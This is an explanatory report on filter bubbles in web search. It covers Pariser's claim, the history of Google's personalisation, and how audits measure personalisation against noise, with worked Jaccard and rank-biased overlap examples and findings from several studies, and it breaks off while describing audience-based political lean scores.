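# Filter bubbles in web search: how political and demographic skew is measured and what audits have found

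## The filter bubble claim and how search engines tailor results

A filter bubble is the narrowing of what a person sees online toward their existing views, caused by a system's tailoring rather than the person's own choices. The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and made it famous with a talk and a book in 2011. Pariser's argument covered several kinds of website, including Facebook, but search engines were central to it because most people assumed that everyone who typed the same words got the same results. If results are instead tailored to each user's politics, people who search in good faith to learn something will end up with the views they already held.

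Researchers have since run many audits of search engines, which are studies that test a system from outside by feeding it controlled or recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. They have looked for three different faults, which public debate tends to merge. Results may differ from person to person, they may lean one way politically for everybody, or they may portray social groups unequally, as when an image search for a profession returns almost nothing but men. Evidence for one fault is not evidence for the others, because a search engine could have any one of them alone.

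### From query to results page

Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* outlines how the most widely used search engine chooses its results. Language models estimate what the words in a query mean, correct the spelling and add synonyms, so that a search for "change laptop brightness" also finds a manufacturer's page on how to "adjust" it. Ranking systems then pick out matching pages from hundreds of billions, partly by looking for the query's words in headings and text and partly by using anonymised records of how earlier searchers behaved. Among the relevant pages, they favour those that prominent websites link to and, other things being roughly equal, those that load quickly and work on a phone. The weights vary with the query, so freshness counts for more in a search about today's news than in a search for a definition. The results also depend on the searcher's location,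 past searches and settings.

All of these factors except the last work the same way for everyone who types the same words. A political lean could still enter the results, for instance through which sites link to which, but every searcher would get the same lean.

The results page is everything the search engine shows for one query. Its main part is the organic results, which are ranked, unpaid links, each with a snippet of text. Around them, Google may place labelled advertisements, a block of videos, AI-written text, and Top Stories, a box of current news articles. An engine can tailor one of these parts without changing another.

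### What Pariser claimed

Pariser got the idea from a December 2009 Google blog post announcing personalised search for everyone. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview in The Marginalian, he described reading the post, trying a search alongside a friend, and finding their results almost entirely different.

*How the net traps us all in our own little bubbles*, an extract from the book (Pariser, 2011), describes the best-known version of this test. In the spring of 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news. Only one friend's first page had links about the spill; the other had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. Google also reported about 180 million results for one friend and 139 million for the other.

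Both friends were educated, white, left-leaning women in the north-eastern United States. Pariser thinks their similarity strengthens his case, because someone less like them, such as an elderly Republican in Texas, would presumably see even more different results. But the example counts against his case at least as much, because the women shared their politics, so a difference in politics cannot explain why their pages differed. Two people and one query are also too few to rule out noise, the differences between identical searches that come from timing, data centres, tests or chance.

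Pariser's political examples about search are conjectures. Pariser writes that a search for "stem cells" might give opposed results to scientists who support the research and activists who oppose it, and that "proof of climate change" might do the same for an environmentalist and an oil executive. Pariser did observe political filtering, but on Facebook, where links from conservative friends stopped appearing in the news feed, according to another excerpt in GOOD's *What the Ultra-Personalized Internet Is Hiding from You*.

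None of this makes the claim false. It does mean that in 2011 the claim about search was mostly a prediction, and a compound one. For it to hold, four things must be true together:

1. People who type the same query see different results.
2. The differences follow the searchers' politics.
3. The sources that each person sees become narrower because of those differences.
4. People's beliefs, or the divisions between them, change as a result.

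The first link can easily hold without the second. Two people in different cities who search for "pizza" see different restaurants regardless of their politics. To test the second link, researchers need to place websites on a political scale, and many use an audience score, which estimates a site's lean from who shares or visits it. Even if the second link holds, the third may not. An engine could show a conservative and a liberal the same ten results in a slightly different order, or change one result out of ten, and each would still see much the same range of sources. The fourth link concerns people's minds, so comparing results pages cannot establish it.

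A weak effect at one step of the filter bubble argument also limits the effect at the next. Suppose, for illustration, that personal history changes one search result in ten, and that one in five of those changes moves the page towards the searcher's own political side. Then political tailoring affects one result in fifty. A study that reported only the first figure would make political tailoring look five times as common as it was.

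"Narrower" is also ambiguous. In the interview with The Marginalian, Pariser worries that filters favour whatever people click on, such as sex and gossip, and crowd out serious news, such as the war in Afghanistan. This could happen to people on the left and right alike. In an excerpt from a New York Times essay, Pariser, in *The Filter Bubble*, worries instead about an internet that returns only what fits a person's "already established point of view". This second worry bears on ideological segregation, the degree to which people of different politics see or visit different sources. Pariser also insists that each person is alone in the bubble, but filter bubbles would divide people into two political camps only if the bubbles of people who vote the same way resembled one another.

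### Three things that are not filter bubbles

Selective exposure is the narrowing of what people see through their own choices. Pariser contrasted this with personalisation: people who turn on Fox News know what kind of filter they are choosing, but they neither choose nor see a personalised filter. The line is harder to draw in search than on television. Searchers choose their query and which links to click, and those clicks may then affect later rankings. Someone who always picks the same newspaper may start to see it ranked higher, and so pick it even more often. Tailoring then amplifies the person's original choice, and researchers who look only at which pages people end up visiting cannot tell how much each contributed.

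An echo chamber is a social setting in which people mostly hear their own opinions repeated by others who share them. It depends on who people associate with, so a mailing list or a village pub can be an echo chamber without any ranking system.

Search results can also lean the same way for everyone. In this report, skew means a departure of results from a stated baseline in one political or demographic direction. The baseline is the distribution of results that a study treats as neutral, and the choice of baseline is often contentious. Suppose a search engine showed every American the same page of ten results, seven of them from left-leaning outlets. Many people would object, but this would not be a filter bubble, because conservatives would see a good deal of material from the other side, quite possibly more than they would have chosen themselves.

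### From questionnaires to a signed-out history

Google (2004) announced its first personalised web search, as an experiment, on March 29 of that year. According to Search Engine Journal, users picked their interests from 13 categories and 200 subcategories, and someone who chose soccer would then get different results for "world's best goalies" than someone who chose hockey. A slider on the results page set how strongly these interests counted, so the filtering was visible to users.

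The following year, Google began tailoring results to people's behavior rather than to what they told it. Internet News' *With Google, It's Personal* reported that the company would use past searches and clicks, but only for people signed in to an account.

The change that alarmed Pariser came on December 4, 2009, when Google extended personalisation to people who had not signed in. Danny Sullivan, then a journalist covering the search industry, explained how it worked in Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone’s Search Results*. Google kept a record of each browser's searches and clicks for 180 days. If someone often clicked on Amazon's listings, Google boosted Amazon in that person's later results. The boost didn't help Amazon when the person was looking for a plumber, but it could move a site from just outside the first page onto it. People could opt out, but personalisation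 was on by default.

Audiences had already been asking Sullivan whether a conservative would see only conservative sites. Google said no. Its product manager Johanna Wright said the company wanted personalised results to be "skewed to the user" without making the rest of the web unavailable. But Google would not tell Sullivan what share of searches it personalised, or how many links changed when it did, so outsiders could not check its assurance.

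Google responded to the wider debate in November 2011 with *Some thoughts on personalization*, a post by Amit Singhal, a senior engineer. Singhal said that search was not advanced enough to conclude that a person wanted the New York Times and not the Wall Street Journal, and that Google would want to show a variety of sources even if it were. But the post also said that Google looked at which sites a person generally visited for a given topic. That seems to be enough information for a search engine to favour one newspaper over another, whether or not anyone at Google was confident about which one the person wanted.

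Schwartz reported in *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results* that Google told CNBC in September 2018 that very little personalisation remained. Google said the remaining personalisation used only the searcher's location or the immediate context of a prior search. Its tests had found that personalisation seldom improved results. Pandu Nayak, who led ranking, said that a query usually carries so much context "that the opportunity for personalization is just very limited."

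A fuller account from that November survives as a trial exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Sullivan had by then left journalism and was Gomes's colleague at Google, and the exhibit contains their emails and a draft blog post under Sullivan's byline (Gomes and Sullivan, 2018). According to the draft, Google never personalises Top Stories, rarely personalises the ranking of other results, and does not build demographic profiles for use in search. Sullivan hoped the post would move people away from "all the negatives", including the filter bubble. The draft also does not match the statement to CNBC, because one of its examples is a slight lift for a video provider that someone often uses to watch movies, which requires a longer memory than the immediate context of a prior search.

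The two statements also differ on what counts as personalisation. Google included location when it spoke to CNBC, but not in the draft. In this report, personalisation means changes based on what the engine knows about one person, such as search history or account data. Localisation means changes based on where the search takes place, which are the same for everyone in that place.

### What Google now documents

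Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) reported in May that Google would introduce two separate settings. One controls whether Google saves a person's search history, and the other, Personalized Recommendations, controls whether Google uses account information to tailor what it shows. A person can therefore let Google save their history but turn off the tailoring.

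Location is one of the most visible influences on search results. Google takes it from the internet address or the device and displays it at the foot of the page. A search for "football" will probably bring up the Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London. Adjusting results to location in this way is called localisation. If the current location is not available, Google can use the general area of someone's past searches, and a result that looks local then depends on a personal record.

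Search engines also tailor results by language and device type. The language of a query largely determines the language of the results. Google says on its help pages that the device determines which app store a link leads to and which results suit the screen. Neither factor has an obvious connection with politics, although people who search in different languages will read different newspapers.

Activity earlier in a search session can also affect results. If someone searches for "travel" and then for "Spain", Google may favour results about travel to Spain. If someone clicks a result and returns to the page, Google may show related results. Google classes recent searches as context, not personalisation, so they still affect results after someone switches personalisation off.

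Account history is the signal closest to what Pariser feared. The list in Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* includes age, gender, home and work addresses, likes and saved items, activity across Google's sites and apps, and data from outside services that the user has linked. This contrasts sharply with the 2018 draft, in which Google disclaimed demographic profiles altogether. But the list covers Maps, Shopping, news feeds and AI answers as well as web search (where a feature called Personal Intelligence draws on a user's own information). It also describes only what Google *can* use, so it does not show that a person's age changes the ranking of any ordinary link.

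Google can tailor search results even for people who are signed out. In *Search customisation is on*, the text of a setting for signed-out users, Google says it uses searches from the same browser to make results more relevant. Its *Privacy Policy* adds that it stores signed-out activity under identifiers tied to the browser, application or device. Someone who signs out to see what everyone else sees may therefore still get results influenced by their own recent searches. A fresh browser comes closer to showing what others see, though its location and language can still affect the results.

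When Google tailors a page, it can reorder individual links or move whole blocks, for example by putting videos above web links for someone who prefers video. It can also raise a page that the person has visited several times before. Google says in *How Search works with your activity* that for most searches, users will get the same results as anyone else who types the same query in the same place. The 2018 draft ruled out personalising Top Stories, but users can now name Preferred Sources that they want to see there more often.

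### The "Try without" link

Google now tells signed-in users at the bottom of the results page whether it has personalised their results. If it has, users can click "Try without" to reload the search without personalisation and without changing their settings. Search Engine Land's *Google Search makes it easier to search without personalization* explains that the link adds "pws=0" to the search URL, an option that has existed since at least 2009.

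Comparing results pages with and without personalisation gives anyone a rough test of the first step in Pariser's argument. The person, place and device stay the same, while the account-based tailoring is removed. Google warns that the two pages may look identical because personalisation had too little effect to change the results. The second page still depends on location, language, device and recent searches, so it is not neutral. It also comes from a new search made a few seconds later, so a small difference between the pages may be noise.

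### DuckDuckGo and Yahoo

Other search engines have made different promises. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) compared the published policies of Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. DuckDuckGo advertises itself on privacy, and Yahoo's main business is email and news. The table gives their reading of which signals each company says it uses.

| Signal | Google | DuckDuckGo | Yahoo |
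|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Approximate, through a proxy | Yes |
| Language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Device type | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Past searches on the engine | When signed in | No | Yes |
| Browsing on other sites | No | No | Yes |
| Earlier engagement with content | When signed in | No | No |
| Private data such as email | No | No | When signed in |

DuckDuckGo says it logs neither internet addresses nor search histories, which would leave it almost nothing to personalise with. Yahoo is the most open about tailoring, and says it uses past searches and browsing across its services. The entry for Google's past searches needs correcting, because Google's setting for signed-out users lets it use searches from the same browser. Damião and colleagues also tested the engines with synthetic users, and some of their results conflict with the companies' stated policies. Synthetic users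 are automated browsers, each with a location and a browsing history, that the engines treat as people.

### Google's denial, and what it leaves open

Google says that "Google Search does not put people in 'filter bubbles'." In its account of its ranking systems, the company's main reasons are that it does not design them to infer sensitive characteristics such as race, religion or political affiliation, and that people can search for whatever they like.

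Google's denial depends a good deal on its definition of filter bubbles as situations in which people *only* come across content that reinforces what they already believe. Pariser sometimes wrote in those terms too. But the denial would still be true if an engine tilted each person's results noticeably towards that person's side, as long as some other content appeared. The point about people's freedom to search for what they choose is correct, but it doesn't address what the engine does with a query once someone has typed it.

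The claim about design is more substantial, but it addresses a narrower question than the one at issue. A search engine can respond to things that are correlated with politics without representing politics at all. If 60 of 100 conservatives and 10 of 100 liberals regularly click on Fox News, an engine that raises the sites each person regularly clicks will raise Fox News for six times as many conservatives as liberals. The results then differ along party lines, even though the engine has no field for party membership and has inferred nothing about anyone's views.

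The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the same as in the Amazon boost of 2009, applied to a news site instead of a bookshop. In a sceptical June 2011 review of Pariser's argument, Slate granted that a news source, whether Fox News or the New York Times, will rise in the rankings of a person who consistently clicks on it. Location could have a similar effect, since people in the same area often vote alike, and so could age or gender if Google used them in ranking.

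How much this matters depends on the size of the lift. If a favoured outlet moves from fifth place to fourth, the second link in the chain holds but the third barely does. If it displaces everything else on the first page, Pariser was right. Google said in 2011, again to Slate, that it had algorithms "designed specifically to limit personalization and promote variety", and these may well keep the lift small. But that statement describes the system's design, and finding out how far the results differ in practice requires comparing the pages.

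## How audits separate personalisation from chance

Two people who type the same words into Google at the same moment may get different pages even if Google treats them alike. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), list several reasons. Google constantly updates its index of the web, so a search made a minute later may find a new page. Its data centres hold slightly different copies of that index. It adjusts results to the location it infers from a searcher's IP address. It also runs A/B tests, in which it shows some searchers altered results to see what they click.

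Pariser's "BP" test could not rule out chance. Asking a hundred friends instead of two would not have helped, because chance can also make a hundred pages differ. Pariser had no measure of how much results vary between identical searches. Audits measure this by running the same search twice under identical conditions. Any difference between those two pages is noise, and only a larger difference between different users' pages can count as evidence of personalisation.

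### The 2012 experiments

Hannak and colleagues ran their audit in the autumn of 2012, and its design is still a good model. For each feature they tested, they created new Google accounts that differed only in that feature, plus one duplicate. The gender test, for instance, used one male account, one "other" account and two female accounts. The two female accounts should have received the same pages, so any difference between them showed the level of noise.

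Each account then ran 120 queries a day for seven days. Most came from Google's list of popular searches in 2011 and ranged from gadgets and clothing brands to politics, and the team added ten health topics. All the accounts sent the same query at the same moment, so that an update to the index would affect them equally. The team sent every request to a single Google address to avoid differences between data centres, and from neighbouring internet addresses so that Google would place all the accounts in the same area.

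An earlier search can also affect the results of the next one, which the team called carry-over. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, got results about the chain's shops in Hawaii. To find out how long the effect lasted, the team had one browser search for "test" and then "touring", while another searched only for "touring". When the first browser's searches were less than ten minutes apart, the two browsers shared only about seven results out of ten for "touring", because the first also got pages about the Turing test. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the team waited 11 minutes between queries, and 120 queries took most of a day.

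New accounts have almost no history, however, and the filter bubble claim is about people whom Google has tracked for years. So the team also recruited 200 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Their browsers ran 80 searches through the team's server, which had two fresh accounts send each query at the same time. Each search therefore produced three results pages, one from a person with a real history and two from accounts with almost none.

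### Measuring how far two pages differ

Auditors need a number for the difference between two pages, and the choice of number affects what they can find. The simplest is the Jaccard index, which ignores order. It divides the number of links that appear on both pages by the number that appear on at least one:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The index ranges from 0, when the pages have no links in common, to 1, when they have the same links. Suppose page S lists the results a, b, c, d, e and page T lists b, a, c, f, e. Four links appear on both pages and six appear in total, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The index falls quickly as pages differ, so it is well below 0.8 here even though each page shares four of its five links with the other.

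Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of changes that turns one list into the other:

d(S, T) = min (insertions + deletions + substitutions + swaps of neighbours)

In the example, the distance is 2, because it takes one swap (a with b) and one replacement (d with f). The weakness of edit distance is that it counts a swap at the top of the page the same as one at the bottom, where few people look.

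In *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. The first step is to find the agreement at each depth d, which is the number of links that the two top-d lists share, divided by d (*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, 2024).

| Depth | Top of page S | Top of page T | Links shared | Agreement |
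|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b | b, a | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | a, b, c | b, a, c | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, f | 3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | b, a, c, f, e | 4 | 4/5 |

Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these agreements:

RBO(S, T, p) = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + p³A₄ + …)

The auditor chooses p, a number between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the first few results. With p at 0.8, the five depths in the table contribute 0.2 × (0 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.384 + 0.328), or 0.43. The sum continues down the list, so a final value requires an assumption about the results below the fifth. If agreement stays at 4/5, the total is 0.69. With p at 0.95 it would be 0.78, because the disagreement about first place matters less. Two studies can therefore report different similarity for the same pages because they chose different values of p.

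None of these measures contains any politics. Replacing one left-leaning newspaper with another changes them exactly as much as replacing it with Fox News.

### Subtracting the noise

To isolate the effect of a feature, an auditor subtracts the difference between two identical control accounts from the difference between the test account and its control. If the test account differs from its control by 0.18 (measured, for example, as one minus the Jaccard index) and the two controls differ from each other by 0.11, the feature accounts for 0.18 − 0.11 = 0.07. An auditor without a second control would report 0.18, more than two and a half times the actual effect.

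Because the 0.07 is an average, auditors can't tell from it which links on a particular page are there because of the feature. It is also only as accurate as the estimate of noise. If the two controls differ by 0.05 one day and 0.17 the next, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.07, so auditors repeat the comparison over many queries and days.

In a pilot test reported in an extended version of the 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) checked whether Google returned different results over encrypted and unencrypted connections. Two encrypted browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998, so there was almost no noise in which links appeared. Between an encrypted and an unencrypted browser the index was 0.95, which leaves an effect of about 0.05. To compare the order of results, they used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of results two lists rank in the same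 order and how many they rank in opposite orders, and equals 1 when the lists match. Tau was 0.88 between the two encrypted browsers and 0.79 between an encrypted and an unencrypted one, which leaves an effect of 0.09.

Encryption affected which links appeared many times more than noise did, but it affected their order slightly less (0.09, compared with 0.12 for noise). Hannák and colleagues' conclusion that noise mattered more than encryption is therefore right only for the order of the links. This matters because the recruited users in the main study had to search over an unencrypted connection, while their controls used an encrypted one.

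### What the experiments found

A result was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ between a recruited user's page and a fresh account's page than between the pages of two fresh accounts. Hannak and colleagues summarise this as personalisation changing 11.7% of results.

The researchers call the 11.7-point figure a lower bound because Google said it switched off some kinds of personalisation on unencrypted pages. But some of the 11.7 points may come from the unencrypted connection rather than from personalisation. In the pilot test, the connection itself changed some links, and the two controls cannot detect this effect because both used encrypted connections.

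Much of the remaining personalisation was based on location. The most personalised queries included Gap, Home Depot and Nike, and users often saw branches near their homes. All the requests reached Google from the same IP address, so Google must have had some other indication of where these users were. Such results depend on information about the individual user, but a list of nearby shops is very different from a filter bubble. "Greece" and "human rights" were also among the ten most personalised queries, but the overall figure doesn't show whether the changes to their results had a political slant.

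For comparison, *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) describes a study by Salehi and colleagues in which only 53% of results appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised searches. Salehi's team got the unpersonalised results through Startpage, a different search service, and Tor, which relays traffic through other computers, often in other countries. Because this changed much more than the searcher's identity, the result is not reliable evidence of four times as much personalisation.

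The synthetic accounts show which features produced a difference on Google:

| Feature | What the team varied | Effect beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Signed in, signed out, or clearing cookies after each search | Same links, with about two changes of order between signed-in and cookie-free browsers |
| Location | Ten US states | Jaccard index of 0.91, edit distance of 2.12 |
| Browser and operating system | Five browsers, four operating systems | None |
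| Profile | Three genders, ages from 15 to 65 | None |
| Past searches | 100 searches a day typical of one demographic group | None |
| Past clicks | The same searches, with clicks on matching sites | None |
| Browsing elsewhere | Pages from 50 sites a day that one group favours | None |

Hannak and colleagues describe the effect of location as a difference of about one result. It is probably smaller. If one result out of ten changes, the Jaccard index drops to 9/11, or 0.82, so an average of 0.91 means roughly one replacement on every second page. (The extended version gives the same 2.12 as a value of Kendall's tau, which cannot exceed 1, so it is evidently still the edit distance.)

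The team was surprised to find no effect from past activity, and guessed that Google used it only for a few minutes, in the form of carry-over. Later writers have not always reported this finding correctly. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, for example, name browsing history as one of the two factors that mattered.

The histories may have been too varied for Google to detect a single preference, since an account that imitates high earners visits many kinds of site. The extended version reports a much simpler test, which also addresses the worry that a search engine will rank Fox News higher for people who keep clicking on it. Hannák and colleagues assigned one well-known news website to each of ten Google accounts, and one account was assigned Fox News. Each account ran news searches 24 times a day and clicked on its assigned site whenever it appeared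 in the first ten results. After 30 days, the assigned sites ranked almost exactly the same as they did for a control account that never clicked, and the gap had not grown over the month. The same test on Bing gave the same result.

This is good evidence that in 2012 and 2013, consistently clicking on a news site for a month did not noticeably raise its ranking. That seems to conflict with the 2009 account of Google boosting Amazon for people who often clicked on it. Google may have weakened the boost by then, or applied it to shops but not to news. Clicking also could not raise a site that never reached the first ten results, because the account then had nothing to click on. Hannak and colleagues point out that their method can detect personalisation but can't prove its absence, because Google might respond to something they did not vary.

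Results lower on the page changed more often than the top one. In the tests of signing in and location, the first result changed in only about 5% of comparisons, while the seventh changed in 33%. When the first result changed, it had usually swapped places with the second. Differences were largest for politics, but some of the extra difference may be noise. Pages about politics change more from day to day than most, and the comparison of categories pooled all the experiments, including those that found no personalisation.

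The extended version also covered Bing and DuckDuckGo. The figure for 100 recruited Bing users was 15.8 points, while DuckDuckGo showed no noticeable personalisation.

### DuckDuckGo's study of Google

DuckDuckGo's study *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* left out the duplicate control. In the study, 87 volunteers across the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at 9 p.m. Eastern Time on June 24, 2018, first in private windows while signed out and then in their normal browsers. DuckDuckGo competes with Google, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it also released its data and code.

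The main result was that most people saw a page nobody else saw. Of the 76 volunteers searching in private windows on desktop computers, 52 got a unique page for "gun control", 43 for "immigration" and 70 for "vaccinations". DuckDuckGo took this as proof of a filter bubble, arguing that without one, nearly everyone would see the same page. It also dismissed Google's experiments as an explanation, saying they would change the page only slightly and only for a few people.

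Small variations add up more quickly than that argument implies. A page counted as unique if the order of its ten or so links, its news box and its video box matched nobody else's. Suppose that each of these twelve elements has a one in ten chance of being altered at random. Only 28% of pages (0.9^12) would then be unaltered, and the rest would differ from the standard page in many ways. Most people could easily get a unique page even if Google knew nothing about them.

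DuckDuckGo's detailed results show less variation than its headline suggests. For "immigration", 42 people saw videos from Today, MSNBC and NBC News, and another 26 saw the same three outlets with the first two reversed. DuckDuckGo counted the two orders as different variations. The news box for "gun control" was the same for 69 people.

In DuckDuckGo's study, Google's results pages varied between people about as much in private windows as in normal ones. The simplest explanation is that personal history was not causing the variation, since hiding most of it made so little difference. DuckDuckGo concluded instead that private browsing offers no protection from the filter bubble. For that to be true, Google would have to recognise people in private windows, through their internet address or browser settings, and then apply their old profile. This is possible, but the study did not test it.

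DuckDuckGo's best evidence came from edit distances. For "gun control", one person's private and normal pages differed by 1.03 changes on average, while the private pages of two random people differed by 2.89. Something about each searcher therefore stayed constant between searches. But a person's two searches came from the same device, place and internet connection, and may have gone to the same data centre, so the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the person's history. Location seems to have played some part, because the average fell to 2.65 for the "five closest users", presumably meaning the closest geographically. DuckDuckGo had replaced links to local websites by hand, but that would not account for national websites that Google ranks higher in one region than in another.

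The study could have determined whether personal history caused the differences by running new browsers with no history alongside the volunteers' computers. If the new browsers had also differed from one another by 2.89, personal history would have explained none of the difference among the volunteers.

Google made the same objection in a statement to Search Engine Journal (*Google Refutes DuckDuckGo’s Claims of Creating a “Filter Bubble”*). It called the study flawed for assuming that every difference came from personalisation, and said that DuckDuckGo had not controlled effectively for time and location. Google was right about the assumption but less fair about time, since everyone had searched at the same hour. In an email to Axios (*Google search results vary widely by user, new study says*, 2018), Google added that personalisation was infrequent and mostly served to clarify vague searches.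 It gave neither outlet any measurement of noise, though it was far better placed than DuckDuckGo to make one.

### Different pages for identical searchers

In *The Matter of Chance*, Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021) measured how much search result pages vary when there is no real user to personalise for. On February 26, 2020, they ran 200 synthetic users on 100 identical machines in Frankfurt, with one Chrome and one Firefox browser on each. They divided the users among Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. All the browsers searched at the same time for "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders", and erased their cookies and history after every search.

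The pages still differed. For "us elections", only Yahoo in Chrome gave every synthetic user the same top ten links, and even there the order varied. On every other engine, chance partly determined which links made the top ten. This was true of DuckDuckGo too, so its engine would have a filter bubble by the standard the company applied to Google in 2018.

Urman and colleagues question whether a single duplicate account, as in the 2013 audit, is enough to measure the noise that auditors subtract, because chance may not affect all identical searchers equally. They instead compared every possible pair of synthetic users. The 33 on Google alone make 528 pairs, which give a range of differences rather than a single number. They also found that results for Trump were generally less stable than those for Biden or Sanders, so an auditor should measure noise separately for each query. An estimate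 from a stable query would be too small for "donald trump", and the auditor would mistake the excess for personalisation.

Their figures come from one day in one city. Each machine had its own internet address, but all the addresses were in the same range. They also describe the agreement in rank-biased overlap as a Jaccard index, which differs from the standard definition and would give lower values (4/6 instead of 4/5 at depth five in the example above).

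Urman and colleagues worry that this kind of randomness leaves some voters less informed than others. It may, but it can't produce a filter bubble, because conservatives and liberals have the same chance of getting each results page. An auditor who compares only one conservative account with one liberal account could still mistake it for a filter bubble. The two results pages will almost always differ somewhat, and any political slant in that difference will match the searchers' politics about half the time by chance.

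### Synthetic users, recruited participants and donated data

Audits of search engines have become common. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 algorithm audits and found that 25 concerned search. Search audits differ mainly in whose results they collect, and those with more control are usually less realistic.

| Design | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users | Time, place, device and history, with exact duplicates to measure noise | Real histories and real choices of query |
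| Recruited participants with a browser extension | Which pages the software records and, in some designs, when it searches | An exact duplicate of each person, and people who refuse tracking |
| Donated data | Little beyond the choice of which records to analyse | A simultaneous control page, and whatever people did not keep or share |

With synthetic users, a researcher can change one feature at a time to identify a cause. Ulloa and colleagues started all their browsers at the same minute and began a new search every seven minutes, so that a browser delayed by a slow page could still start the next search with the others. But a history built by a script over a few weeks is a poor copy of one that a person has built over years, so finding no effect with it does not rule out an effect for real people. Search engines can also detect the scripts. In the 2020 study, Yandex blocked so many browsers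 that only 19 of 32 completed the search for "us elections".

Browser extensions record the results pages that real people receive, which can reflect everything the engine knows about them. Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* describes a project by researchers at Rutgers, Stanford and Northeastern in which 1,021 people installed one. Participants normally search at different times and for different things, so their pages differ for reasons other than personalisation, and researchers can't remove those differences afterwards. An extension can reduce this problem by running the searches itself. Urman and colleagues describe a German study by Puschmann in which a plug-in sent political queries to Google at regular intervals from volunteers' own browsers. This keeps the real histories and fixes the timing, but the volunteers no longer choose the queries.

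Donated data are records that people hand over, such as screenshots or an exported search history. They can cover searches made before the study began, when people had no reason to change their behaviour. Hannák and colleagues decided against asking for screenshots because people would upload too few and the researchers could not run a control search at the same moment. Without that control, researchers can see which results people got but cannot tell whether personalisation caused them.

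The 2012 study paired recruited users with fresh accounts, which combined the strengths of the first two designs. But it needed a server between each user and Google, and Google already refused such connections for encrypted searches. Anyone repeating the study today has to find another way to send the two searches together.

### What access auditors have now

All these designs work from outside the search companies, which can already explain some of the noise. Google, for example, knows which experiment each searcher was in. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online services, could in principle let researchers get this information. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that Article 40 of the act gives researchers two routes. They can ask a company directly for data that are already public, or apply to a national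 regulator for internal data. The second route opened on October 29, 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025).

Vetted researchers' data access under the EU's Digital Services Act has so far produced nothing for search. The European Commission had counted 49 applications by May 19, 2026, most of them for social media data (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). None had led to access by then (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on search engines that regulators had still not approved any applications for internal data, as summarised in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

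The conditions are demanding. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, inside or outside the EU, and have no commercial interest in the work. They must study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as harm to elections, and show that they can't get the data any other way. They must also apply separately for each company, which makes it slow to compare Google with Bing. Among search services, the rules cover only Google, Bing and ChatGPT, which the EU classes as a search engine for this purpose. The companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial, so applicants may have to guess what to ask for. Bruns notes that researchers specifically asked for data on A/B tests when the EU was drafting the rules. With such data, an auditor could remove a large source of noise directly instead of estimating it.

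On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision under the Digital Markets Act that requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. The decision is meant to help those rivals compete, and it does not give academic auditors their own way to get the data.

Most auditors therefore still depend on collecting pages automatically, which Google tries to prevent. In the United States, Google sued SerpApi, a company that sends it automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. Google argued that bypassing its defences against scraping broke a law on circumventing copyright protection. A federal judge rejected the claim about ordinary search results on July 20, 2026 and dismissed the rest on November 9 (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). The judge reasoned in July that blocking scrapers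 from results anyone can see is not, on its own, copyright protection (Southern, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, 2026). The November ruling gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint (Schwartz, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026).

The rulings help audits of overall skew more than audits of personalisation. Pages bought from a scraper come from the scraper's own searches, so they can help show whether results lean one way for everybody. To study personalisation, researchers still need their own synthetic users or the browsers of real people. Losing a copyright claim also doesn't oblige Google to answer automated searches, and it can keep blocking the automated browsers it detects.

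## How the political lean of results is scored

To tell whether a conservative's search results are more conservative than a liberal's, auditors need to place each result on a political scale, because the Jaccard index measures only how much the two sets of results overlap. They have based the scale on who shares a website, editorial ratings, the wording of the page, the judgement of paid readers, and which parties or issues the page mentions. Below, negative scores mean left and positive scores mean right, with the signs reversed for studies that used the opposite convention.

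### Audience scores

An audience score rates a website's political lean by the politics of the people who share it, regardless of what its articles contain. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, built theirs from a large panel of Twitter users they could identify as registered voters. For each website, they compared the fraction of registered Republicans who had shared links to it with the fraction of registered Democrats who had. They dropped any website with fewer than 50 shares.

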